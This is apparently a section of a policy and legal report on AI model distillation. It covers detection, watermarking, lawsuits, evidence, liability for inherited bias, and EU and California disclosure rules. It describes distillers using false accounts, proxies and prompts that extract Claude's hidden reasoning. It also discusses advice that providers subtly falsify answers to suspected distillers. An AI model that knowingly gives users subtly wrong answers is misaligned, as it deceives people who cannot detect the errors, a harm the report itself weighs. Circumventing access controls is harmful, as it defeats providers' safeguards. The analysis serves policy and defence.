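The agencies advise American companies to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers to make the answers less useful as training data. This could mean making the answers less detailed or adding mistakes. Adding mistakes would deliberately plant errors in the student model, much as Chaudhari and colleagues planted advertisements.

Distillers would probably catch the most obvious mistakes. The agencies say that the companies run quality checks to detect such countermeasures. A wrong answer to a mathematics problem is easy to find and discard, but a subtle security flaw in a program or a false medical detail is much harder to spot. The student model is therefore most likely to inherit the errors that its users would also find hardest to notice. Those users would include Americans, since companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash build on Chinese models.

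Altered answers could also reach people even if no model is trained on those answers. When Moonshot forwarded its customers' questions to Claude, a deliberate mistake in Claude's answer would have gone straight to a customer who thought Kimi had written it. Such mistakes would also reach the students and programmers who use proxy services.

Imperfect detection also puts legitimate customers at risk. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports that Anthropic's classifiers have a false-positive rate below 0.1%, but that they can still block legitimate requests and customers can be charged for them. If a provider received 100 million legitimate requests and 3 million requests from distillers each day, a classifier that flagged 0.1% of the legitimate requests and 90% of the distillers' requests would flag 100,000 legitimate requests and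 2.7 million from distillers.

| Distillers' requests per day | Distillers' requests flagged | Legitimate requests flagged | Legitimate share of all flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 2.7 million | 100,000 | 4% |
| 30,000 | 27,000 | 100,000 | 79% |

If the defence works and distillers' traffic falls a hundredfold, most of the altered answers go to legitimate customers. Unlike a customer whose request is blocked, one who receives a subtly wrong answer does not know that something went wrong.

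Deliberate errors would also make a student's flaws harder to trace. An auditor who found a strange mistake in a student would normally check whether the suspected teacher makes it too. If the provider had added the mistake only to answers for suspected distillers, the teacher would answer the auditor correctly and would not appear to be the source. Only the provider's records could show where the mistake came from.

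Providers can make distillation less useful without giving anyone false information. Anthropic now has Claude summarise its reasoning for all users and stops new accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation to extract the reasoning. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that the company's new methods have cut harvested data by around 90% to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) gives the same result as a reduction in reasoning tokens, so distillers may still be collecting many of Claude's final answers. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes a similar mix of model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement.

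A provider could strengthen the evidence by making a harmless change to the answers it gives suspected accounts. It could use distinctive but accurate wording, selected at random and recorded in advance. If a new model later favored that wording, but not other wordings the provider had recorded and never used, this would suggest that its developer had trained on those answers. Unlike a general watermark, the pattern would also point to the accounts that had collected them.

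## Proving in law that one model was distilled from another

No American statute deals specifically with distillation, so a teacher's owner would have to sue under general law. In *The Law of Knowledge Distillation*, Lee (2026) argues that the legal stakes depend on how the student's developer got access to the teacher, and on which contracts or statutes limited that access. The table lists the four main legal claims.

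| Claim | What the teacher's owner must prove | What it must prove about the student's training |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | It owns a valid copyright, and the defendant copied protected expression | The training data or the student contains that expression |
| Breach of contract | A binding agreement, a breach and a resulting loss | The defendant trained a competing model on the outputs, if that is the term it broke |
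| Trade secrets | The defendant acquired or used, by improper means, valuable information that the owner took reasonable steps to keep secret | The answers used in training revealed the secret |
| Unauthorised computer access | The defendant got past a barrier to a computer and obtained information, causing at least $5,000 of loss in a year | Nothing |

Nobody knows how courts would rule on these claims, because no developer appears to have sued over distillation as of early December 2026. Henderson and Lemley (2025) found in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that developers had suspended some accounts for breaking their terms but had never sought damages or a court order.

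### Copyright

US copyright law requires a human author. In 2023 the US Copyright Office said that it would not register material a machine produces without creative input from a person, and that writing a prompt is often not enough. Most of a teacher model's answers therefore probably have no copyright to infringe. Henderson and Lemley think any copyright in them would more likely belong to the user who wrote the prompts, who in a distillation case is the defendant.

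Copyright also protects expression, not ideas, methods or style. A student model that learns its teacher's way of solving equations, or its tone, has copied nothing that copyright covers. But sequence distillation copies the teacher's exact words into a training set, which would give an owner with a valid copyright its best argument. The defendant would reply that training on the text is fair use, as AI companies argue when publishers sue them.

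The owner could instead claim that the student is an unauthorised copy of the teacher. Fenwick's *DeepSeek, Model Distillation, and the Future of AI IP Protection* expects this argument to face significant legal challenges. A distilled student has its own weights, and its developer never sees the teacher's weights or code. Henderson and Lemley also doubt that weights can be copyrighted, because they are functional and produced by an automated process. Philipp's *From Prompt to Clone* (2026) concludes that distillation is unlikely to infringe copyright under existing US law.

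The EU, unlike the United States, gives database makers a separate right in their databases. This right protects investment in collecting existing data rather than in creating new data, so it probably doesn't cover answers that a model writes on request.

### Contract

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of breaching its terms of service and regional restrictions, Fortune (2026) reported. American courts usually enforce terms that a user has clicked to accept, as anyone opening a Claude account must do. Some of the alleged breaches would be fairly easy to prove. A provider can show from its own logs that someone opened accounts under false names or from a blocked country, without knowing how the answers were used.

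The loss from such a breach may be small if the account holders paid for their use. The greater harm comes from a rival model, and to recover damages for that harm, the provider would have to prove that the defendant broke the term against training competing models. This term is also the hardest to enforce, because courts may find that it is anticompetitive or conflicts with federal copyright law.

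The conflict arises because contracts are a matter of state law, and federal law overrides state-law rights that amount to copyright. This is called preemption, and it can apply even to material that has no copyright. Courts disagree about how far it reaches:

- In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court in Chicago enforced a ban on commercial use of a database. It reasoned that a contract binds only the two parties, whereas copyright binds everyone.
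- In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), an appeals court in New York rejected a contract claim by a lyrics website. Genius did not own the lyrics that Google had allegedly copied, and the court held that it was claiming the kind of control that only copyright can give.
- In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a trial judge in California rejected X's claims over the scraping of public posts. He wrote that X was trying to "entrench its own private copyright system".

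Henderson and Lemley consider the Genius case almost identical to distillation, because the teacher model's owner, like Genius, would be trying to control text it does not own. The result could therefore depend on where the owner sues. The law is least settled in California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based.

A negotiated contract gives a stronger basis for a claim, and the judge in X's case said that his reasoning did not concern individual bargains between sophisticated companies. A distiller that clicked through standard terms has made no such bargain. Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* (2025) describes a dispute over a negotiated contract, in which the legal publisher Fastcase sued Alexi for using licensed data in a generative AI product. Alexi replied that the licence was never meant to exclude such use.

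Even an enforceable contract binds only those who agreed to it. Suppose a programmer uses Claude through a proxy service, which saves the conversation and sells it to a data broker, who sells it to a model developer. The developer never agreed to Anthropic's terms. The proxy probably broke them, but it may be a small business with few assets. Henderson and Lemley add that AI companies generally let users share outputs and claim no ownership of them, so the companies have no property right they could use to restrict later buyers of the text.

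Resale is already common. The NSA, CISA and the FBI warn that proxies make distillation harder to trace. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes buying other people's conversations as much harder to stop than querying a model directly. The model's owner could accuse the buyer of inducing the seller to break its contract, but the owner would need evidence that the buyer arranged the breach. Such a claim would be stronger against MiniMax, which Anthropic says set up a reseller through a shell company, than against a company that bought existing transcripts.

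### Trade secrets

Trade-secret law can apply to some of these buyers, because it covers anyone who acquires a secret and knows, or has reason to know, that someone obtained it improperly. But it is hard to identify a secret, since anyone with an account can see a teacher model's ordinary answers. US law also allows people to study a product to work out its secrets, which is one reason Guan, in *Towards a Balanced Legal Framework of AI Distillation*, considers trade-secret claims weak.

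The owner can reply that improper means include misrepresentation, which would cover accounts opened under false identities. The owner can also argue that collecting millions of answers can reveal far more than an ordinary customer would learn. A federal appeals court accepted a similar argument in *Compulife v. Newman*, where the defendants had copied a large part of an insurance database by requesting quotes that anyone could see one at a time. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, doubts that this case helps AI companies, because it concerned an existing database and allegedly copied code.

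Sokhansanj wrote in July 2026 that the case would be different if distillers could obtain a model's full hidden reasoning, but that there was no evidence they could. Anthropic has since reported that Moonshot and DeepSeek made Claude write out reasoning it normally withholds. If Anthropic can prove this, its trade-secret claim is much stronger than one based on ordinary answers, because customers never see the full reasoning and Anthropic took steps to hide it. Moonshot and DeepSeek could still argue that those steps were inadequate, or that the reasoning contained nothing a competitor did not already know.

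Courts have little case law to guide them. According to Sokhansanj, one recent lawsuit treated jailbreaking (using prompts to get around a model's restrictions) as misappropriation of trade secrets, but it settled before a ruling on the merits. xAI's suit against OpenAI concerned departing employees, not distillation, but it shows what a complaint needs. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) reports that the judge dismissed the suit in February 2026 because xAI had described the actions of eight former employees without pointing to misconduct by OpenAI itself. She dismissed it again on 15 June, this time without permission to amend, according to Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*. A teacher's owner would similarly have to connect a reseller's conduct to the company that trained the student.

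The EU's trade secrets directive has a similar exception, which allows people to acquire a secret by observing or testing a publicly available product. *You wouldn’t steal a car or clone Claude* (Jenkins, 2026) takes up a debate that involves this directive.

### Unauthorised computer access

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act targets hacking, but distillers mostly ask a model questions, as Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* points out. The Supreme Court narrowed the act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police officer had searched a database in exchange for money, which his department forbade, but the Court held that he did not violate the act because he was entitled to use the database. On the same reasoning, a customer who is allowed to use Claude does not commit computer fraud by training a model on its answers.

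A company that uses false accounts to return after Anthropic has banned it is in a different position. Sokhansanj compares this with *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld the convictions of people who had entered other people's credentials on a public website to extract protected records. Sokhansanj considers the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) a more promising route than trade-secret law. Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context* reports that OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions, which may be evidence for a CFAA claim. It is less clear whether using a proxy to avoid a regional block would be enough.

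The owner wouldn't need to prove anything about the student's training, so winning would establish only that the defendant gained access improperly, not that its model learned from the teacher.

Chinese law may offer a comparable claim. The revised Anti-Unfair Competition Law, in force since October 2025, bars businesses from obtaining a competitor's data through fraud or by getting around technical controls. An American company would have to persuade a Chinese court that its model's answers count as the company's data.

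### What discovery could add

In a US lawsuit, each side can require the other to hand over relevant documents and data, a process called discovery. The teacher's provider already has the queries, and through discovery it could learn whether the defendant stored the answers, what the defendant paid data brokers, and which files were used in which training run. With those files and the checkpoint from just before the training, an expert could run the controlled comparison needed to measure inheritance. The same checkpoint would serve as the reference model in the reference-based test.

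Witnesses can also provide facts that outside tests only suggest. According to Sokhansanj, Elon Musk acknowledged on the witness stand in *Musk v. Altman* that xAI had done at least some distillation of OpenAI's models. This fits Grok-4.7's resemblance to the GPT family in the ATLAS test, although Sokhansanj's account does not identify which Grok models were involved.

Discovery can fail even between American companies. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accuses Musk’s xAI of Destroying Evidence in Court Fight* (2026) reports that, in a separate case, OpenAI accused xAI of directing employees to use messaging tools that automatically delete messages. Discovery is also risky for the company that sues, because the defendant could demand records of how the teacher model was trained, including any that show its owner distilled other companies' models.

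Distillation is harder to prove when the student's developer is in another country. A US court must first have jurisdiction over the foreign company. China's Data Security Law also forbids organisations to give foreign courts data stored in China without government approval. An American judge can order the company to produce the data anyway. If the company refuses, the judge can tell the jury to assume the data was unfavourable, or decide the case against the company by default. These penalties would matter more to Alibaba, whose shares trade in New York, than to a company with no American assets. A default judgment would not establish whether the model was distilled, because nobody would have examined the training data. American companies that use the student, such as Airbnb, could testify about how they use it but would probably know little about how it was trained.

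### How a court would weigh a statistical attribution

Without such records, the owner might have to rely on a statistical test. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party that calls an expert must show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court listed questions a judge can ask about a method:

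- Has anyone tested it?
- Have other experts reviewed it?
- What is its known or potential error rate?
- Do any standards govern its use?
- Do specialists generally accept it?

The reference-based test does best on the first question, since two research groups have tried it on student models whose teachers were known. But the groups found very different false-alarm rates, so a defendant could argue that the true rate is unknown. SCOUT, the test based on grammatical patterns, had no false alarms in its main trials, but its results changed sharply with a setting that has no agreed standard. Both tests date from 2026, so specialists have had little time to accept them.

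An expert would also have to justify applying the test to a commercial model. Rawat and colleagues evaluated it only on students that learned from one teacher in the last stage of training, and left more complicated cases to future work. They also chose most of their teachers and students from different American companies, because they thought most leading models might already have learned from one another. A defence expert could cite that possibility to argue that a student had picked up Claude's patterns from a third model.

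Getting the test admitted is only the first step, because the owner must then show that its claim is more likely true than not. The earlier likelihood ratios indicate how much other evidence it would need. If a positive result multiplies the odds by L, it brings the probability above 50% only if the probability was already above

1 / (1 + L)

| Test | Likelihood ratio | Probability needed from other evidence |
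|---|---|---|
| Reference-based test, original results | 2.6 | 28% |
| Reference-based test, second group's results | 1.1 | 48% |
| Watermark detected from text alone | 450 | 0.2% |

A positive result from the reference-based test could therefore support a case built on account records, but not replace those records. A watermark is much stronger evidence that a student learned from the teacher's text, but it doesn't show who obtained the text or whether they had agreed to the terms of use for the teacher model.

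The other side will also ask who paid for the research. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, the plaintiffs in that case withdrew a key study after OpenAI filed a motion in September 2026 pointing out that their lawyers had funded it without disclosing this. OpenAI could face similar questions if it relied on the reference-based test, since it helped fund that work and employs one of the researchers, though that connection is public.

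### Bills and sanctions

American AI companies have so far turned to the government instead of the courts. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in June, in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, that Anthropic was asking for help against Alibaba and that existing export controls did not cover large-scale unauthorised distillation.

The main bill is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it on 15 April 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0 after a session on 22 April, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*. The bill would require the government to assess distillation campaigns and publish a list of those responsible, and would authorise sanctions against them, as Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains. In mid-November, Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation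 in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass it. If it does not become law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Two other bipartisan proposals would help companies defend themselves against distillation attacks. One would have NIST develop guidance on the attacks (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). The other, introduced in both the House and the Senate, would make it easier for companies to share information about them (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, *Reps. Whitesides and Latta, Sens. Schiff and Banks Introduce Bipartisan Bill*).

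The US government already has some powers to impose penalties. IAPS suggests considering the Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign organisations, and a 2022 law that allows sanctions for serious trade-secret theft. As of mid-October, the government had not put any company on the list over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

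Officials can impose sanctions without first proving distillation to a jury. This avoids the problems of obtaining discovery abroad, but it also means that the evidence may never be tested by cross-examination. Officials can make mistakes. The joint advisory, for example, listed teacher models that were released after the models supposedly distilled from them.

### The case against broad bans

Many of the companies that object to distillation built their own models on other people's work. Axios' *Sony, Warner sue Anthropic, alleging "blatant theft" of intellectual property* (2026) reports that units of Sony Music and Warner Music sued Anthropic on 28 August 2026 for what they called one of the largest thefts of intellectual property in history. In an article on Anthropic's accusations, a picture caption by Jenkins suggests that the company does the same thing it accuses others of doing.

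A company that defends training on books and web pages as fair use is in a weak position to forbid others to train on its model's answers. But fair use does not excuse opening thousands of accounts under false names, and the company can object to that without claiming to own the answers. Henderson and Lemley also see a practical reason for AI companies not to sue. If AI companies persuaded courts to enforce terms of service that forbid training, websites could use the same rulings against them.

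A rule that treated every breach of a provider's terms as theft would also affect people who pose no threat. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) supports H.R. 8283 in principle but says the bill's definition of model extraction is too broad and relies heavily on terms of service. Companies write those terms and could use them to restrict research. For example, researchers had to train other models on o1-mini's careful answers to learn that this could make those models less safe.

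Sokhansanj therefore recommends targeting false accounts and evasion of access controls, and studying how much distillation contributes to dangerous capabilities before going further. One reason given for restraint was that DeepSeek had strong models but relatively few reported exchanges with Claude, which suggested that distillation might matter little. That reason has weakened since July, because Anthropic has reported far more exchanges.

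Broad restrictions could also increase reliance on Chinese models. If American law made it riskier to learn from American models, other open developers would have a reason to switch to Qwen, as the Allen Institute for AI did for some of Olmo 3's data.

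## Legal responsibility for inherited flaws

People whom a distilled model treats unfairly have legal claims of their own, usually against the company that used the model. In a hypothetical case, a distiller fine-tunes an open-weight base model on answers from another company's model, the teacher, and sells the result to a lender. The lender fine-tunes the model further on its own past loan decisions and uses it to decide on new applications. The model approves 60% of applicants from one ethnic group and 45% from another, although the two groups have similar incomes and debts.

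### The lender's liability to the applicants

The rejected applicants would normally bring their claim against the lender, because it made the decisions. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids creditors to discriminate by race, sex and several other characteristics, and buying the model from another company is no defence. EU directives on race and sex discrimination cover services offered to the public. Under them, once an applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the lender has to prove that there was none.

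The applicants have to show how the lender treated them, but they don't have to show how its model learned to do so. They may have trouble showing that the lender meant to discriminate, and would then have to rely on the effects of its decisions. EU law covers neutral-looking practices that put a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the lender can justify them as an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. US law is less favourable to claims based on effects than it was. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed to remove such claims from its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

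The origin of the bias can matter when the lender tries to justify its model. If distilling from a different teacher could have produced an equally accurate model with a smaller gap, the lender will find it hard to argue that the larger gap was necessary.

Applicants can sometimes take legal action against a supplier too. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued Workday, whose software screens candidates for employers. In 2024 a federal judge in California let the claim proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that the German credit agency SCHUFA itself makes an automated decision under data-protection law when lenders rely heavily on its scores. Both companies assessed individual applicants, but the teacher model's owner is further removed because its model never processed a loan application.

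### Recourse and repair

The origin of the bias matters more when the lender tries to recover its losses from the distiller or to fix the model. An expert with access to every version of the model could train one more student from the same base on a control teacher's answers, then give all the versions the same test applications.

| Version of the model | Gap in approval rates |
|---|---|
| Base model | 2 points |
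| Base model distilled from the control teacher | 4 points |
| Base model distilled from the actual teacher | 12 points |
| The same model after the lender's fine-tuning | 15 points |

The inherited part is 12 − 4 = 8 points. The base model accounts for 2 points, distillation from the control teacher adds 2, and the lender's own data adds 3. This division is approximate, because the lender's data might have affected a model with another teacher differently.

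The lender is liable to the applicants for all 15 points, and its claim against the distiller depends on their contract. If the distiller guaranteed that the model would treat ethnic groups equally, it broke that promise regardless of what caused the 12 points. If it promised only to take reasonable care, a court would have to decide whether the distiller should have tested for the problem.

The distiller is unlikely to recover anything from the teacher's owner. Providers' standard terms usually exclude warranties, and DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that permits distillation but gives no warranty. A distiller that used false accounts would also have to admit it to bring a claim. Students can develop flaws that their teachers lack, so the teacher might treat both groups equally when an expert tests it.

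Judging by these figures, replacing the teacher's answers appears to be the better first repair. It would leave a gap of about 7 points, compared with about 12 if the lender corrected only its own data. A lender that cannot trace the bias can still retrain the model and measure the gap again, but it may have to try several remedies.

### The Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault, and it treats software as a product. It will soon replace rules from 1985 and applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, a date settled by a correction in May 2026. Member states have until 9 December to adopt the necessary national laws.

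The rejected applicants can hardly use the directive, which covers only death and personal injury, damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. Under recital 24 of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council on liability* (2024), discrimination and purely economic loss should not trigger liability by themselves. Personal injury includes medically recognised psychological harm, but an applicant who became ill after a rejection would still have to show that the software was unsafe. The Commission had also proposed a directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

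An inherited error can cause the kinds of damage that the directive does cover. Suppose the distiller also sells its model to the maker of a consumer health app. The model repeats a mistake from the teacher's answers and recommends a dangerous dose, and a user falls ill. The user's claim would proceed as follows:

1. The user presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, such as the conversation and a medical report.
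2. The court orders the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. It can protect trade secrets, and it can require the defendant to compile new documents from its records.
3. If the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product is defective. It does the same if the product obviously malfunctioned or broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such damage.
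4. Once the defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the illness if illnesses of this kind typically follow from such a defect.
5. If proof remains excessively difficult despite the disclosure, the user has to show only that a defect, or its causal link to the illness, is likely. The court then presumes it.

The defendant can rebut each presumption. The user does not have to explain how the model works or where its error came from, because the relevant causal link is between the defect and the illness. Disclosure might still identify the teacher model if the distiller's training data is relevant to the defect. But the directive does not regulate disclosure by third parties, so a court could order the teacher's owner to produce its logs only if national law allows it.

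The app's maker is liable, and so is the distiller if its model made the app defective. The teacher's owner is probably not liable, because its model is not part of the app and under recital 13 information does not count as a product, which seems to exclude the teacher's answers. The developer of the base model could be liable as the maker of a component, because the app contains a modified version of its weights. The law may therefore treat reusing a model's weights differently from distillation, even when both pass on the same error.

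A company that substantially modifies another manufacturer's product outside that manufacturer's control becomes liable as a manufacturer. It can avoid liability by proving that the defect relates to a part its modification did not affect. This is difficult for a distiller to prove, since fine-tuning can change every weight. Its best evidence would be that the base model already recommended the same dose.

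Manufacturers also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states can restrict it. Because the defence concerns the defect in the product, it may not help a distiller to point out that inspecting training data often fails to reveal hidden traits. Testing the finished model might still have revealed the dangerous dose.

The injured user can claim full compensation from either company. If the app's maker pays, national law determines how much it can recover from the distiller. The app's maker can recover nothing if it waived that right in their contract and the distiller was a small company when it supplied the model.

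The directive does not cover free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside a commercial activity. A university that publishes a student model without charge would therefore usually not be liable for it, but a company that builds the model into a commercial app would be. The position is less clear for companies such as Alibaba, which release models for free but also sell services based on them, because an activity can be commercial even if the developer charges no money. Some open-weight licences also restrict how people can use a model, so the model may not count as open-source software.

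### Duties along the chain under the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, imposes duties before anyone has suffered harm. It treats assessing a person's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, and providers of high-risk systems must examine their training data for possible biases. This duty was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing it, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring.

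If the distiller sells the model as a system for deciding on loans, the distiller is the provider. If the lender adapts a general-purpose system for that use, Article 25 makes the lender the provider. The original provider must then cooperate and share the necessary information, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. Companies that supply components for a high-risk system must also agree in writing on the information and technical access they will provide. A distiller that queried a teacher without permission has no such agreement with the teacher's owner, who may not know that the lender exists.

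Article 53 also requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for the authorities, tell companies that build on the model about the type and provenance of its training data, and publish a summary of that data. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two requirements unless the model poses a systemic risk.

These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers of models on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to publish their summaries (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*).

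Many distillers probably don't have to publish a training-data summary. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Suppose the base model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, and the distiller trains it three times on 4 billion tokens of the teacher's answers. The distiller's training then totals 12 billion tokens, or 0.08% of the original training. The distiller would normally not have to publish a summary, and the base model's summary would not list the teacher, because the base model's developer never used it.

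### What the EU summary reveals about a teacher

Providers that have to publish a summary of their training content must use the European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025). Section 2.5 covers training on another model's outputs. It explicitly mentions distillation and also includes reinforcement learning from an AI model's feedback. Whether the provider has to name the teacher model depends on how it got the teacher's text.

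| How the provider got or used the teacher's text | Section | Does it have to name the teacher? |
|---|---|---|
| It queried the teacher or had someone do so on its behalf | 2.5 | Yes, if the teacher is a general-purpose model on the market |
| It used an unreleased model as the teacher | 2.5 | No, but it has to give some information about the model |
| It downloaded a public dataset of the teacher's answers | 2.1 | No |
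| It bought existing transcripts from a broker | 2.2.2 | No |
| It collected the answers from web pages | 2.3 | No |

A provider must name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its kind that the provider used. Four billion tokens of R1's answers would make up 0.04% of a 10-trillion-token collection, so a general description would be enough. The template also leaves out models that only cleaned or enriched the data, and it does not require the provider to state how much text each teacher model generated or on what subjects.

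The form is vague partly by design. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* quotes the AI Act's aim of a summary that is comprehensive in scope "instead of technically detailed", so that copyright holders and others can enforce their rights while companies keep their trade secrets. Open Future, which had proposed its own form, argues in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* that the official version accepts broad ranges where holding providers accountable requires precise figures.

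Some companies still disclose a great deal. In its summary for the Nemotron 3 and 3.5 models, NVIDIA names dozens of outside models that generated training data, including versions of Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM and Gemini, and lists 11 specialised teachers of its own. But the summary covers the whole family, so a lender that used one Nemotron model could not tell which of these teachers had contributed to it.

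Other companies name only their own models. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) attributes the synthetic data to xAI's own models, "including Grok". OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and says OpenAI also used unnamed specialised "internal and third-party models".

The record of a model's origins can also stop at its direct teacher. NVIDIA's documentation for Nemotron names DeepSeek-V4-Pro as a teacher, but NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813*, a page about a later version of that model, lists the collection of its training data as "Undisclosed". If DeepSeek's model had inherited a bias from Claude and passed it on to Nemotron, neither document would identify Claude as the source.

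Many summaries are missing or poor. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* lists 80 summaries that its researchers have found and 46 models that seem to need one but lack it. Neither list includes a model from Alibaba, Moonshot or Zhipu. The lab's transparency grades were B for Nemotron's summary, C+ for GPT-6 Astra's, C for Grok 4.5's and D+ for DeepSeek-V4's. Even willing developers make mistakes. Blankvoort and colleagues found that Hugging Face's summary for SmolLM3 omitted the field for teacher models on the market and put the information in the field for unreleased models.

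These grades measure how clear, complete and usable a summary is. The researchers have no access to the training data, so they cannot tell whether a company has left out a teacher model.

### California's disclosure law

California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems that Californians can use to post documentation about their training data (*Civil Code section 3111*). The law covers systems released since the start of 2022. According to Perkins Coie, "developer" includes a company that substantially modifies someone else's system, so the law may apply to distillers that the EU's one-third rule exempts.

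The law requires less disclosure about teacher models, however. A developer has to state whether it used synthetic data generation, and may explain why, but does not have to name the model that produced the data. The law defines synthetic data generation as using "seed data" to create artificial data with some of the same statistical characteristics. That describes invented loan records better than a teacher's answers to questions, so a distiller could argue that it has nothing to report. The law covers systems for members of the public, so it might not apply at all to a model that only the lender's staff use.

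A rejected applicant could not rely on either law to find out which model the lender's model was distilled from. The EU summary is more useful because it can at least provide a list of candidate models for a statistical test or a controlled comparison.

### Component lists and signed records

A standard component list could give the lender more detail than a public summary. Software companies already use such lists, called bills of materials, to find products that contain a faulty piece of code. Two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, can now also describe models and datasets. The distiller's list could give the exact version of the base model, the teacher, the source of the prompts and the date of each training run. If someone later found a bias in that teacher, the lender would know to test its own model.

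A list could also record known biases in the data. NVIDIA reports in the documentation for one of its models that samples from two document collections referred to men more often than to women, and that "White" made up 43% to 44% of mentions of ethnicity, and it recommends bias audits. Such figures can help a lender decide what to test, but they describe web documents and would not reveal a bias in a teacher's answers.

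A digital signature lets the lender check that it has the same file the developer signed. The developer computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one weight, and signs it with a private key. The lender recomputes the hash and uses the matching public key to check it against the signature. The developer can sign the component list in the same way.

A signature does not prove that the list is true, because it is still valid if the distiller leaves out the teacher. Signing hashes of the training files on the day of the training would make it harder to replace the files later with less incriminating ones, but the distiller could still have trained on other files. For a stronger check, an auditor could repeat the training between two saved checkpoints with the declared data. If the result differed clearly from the second checkpoint, the declaration would probably be wrong.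 The auditor would need access to the distiller's checkpoints and code, and the check would cover only the repeated stretch of training.

Outsiders can confirm the base model on a distiller's signed list by comparing weights, without the distiller's help, but they have no equally reliable test for the teacher unless its text carried a watermark. Until such a test exists, the list is mainly useful to the lender as a promise. If a court later finds that the distiller concealed the teacher, the lender can base its claim on a false written statement.
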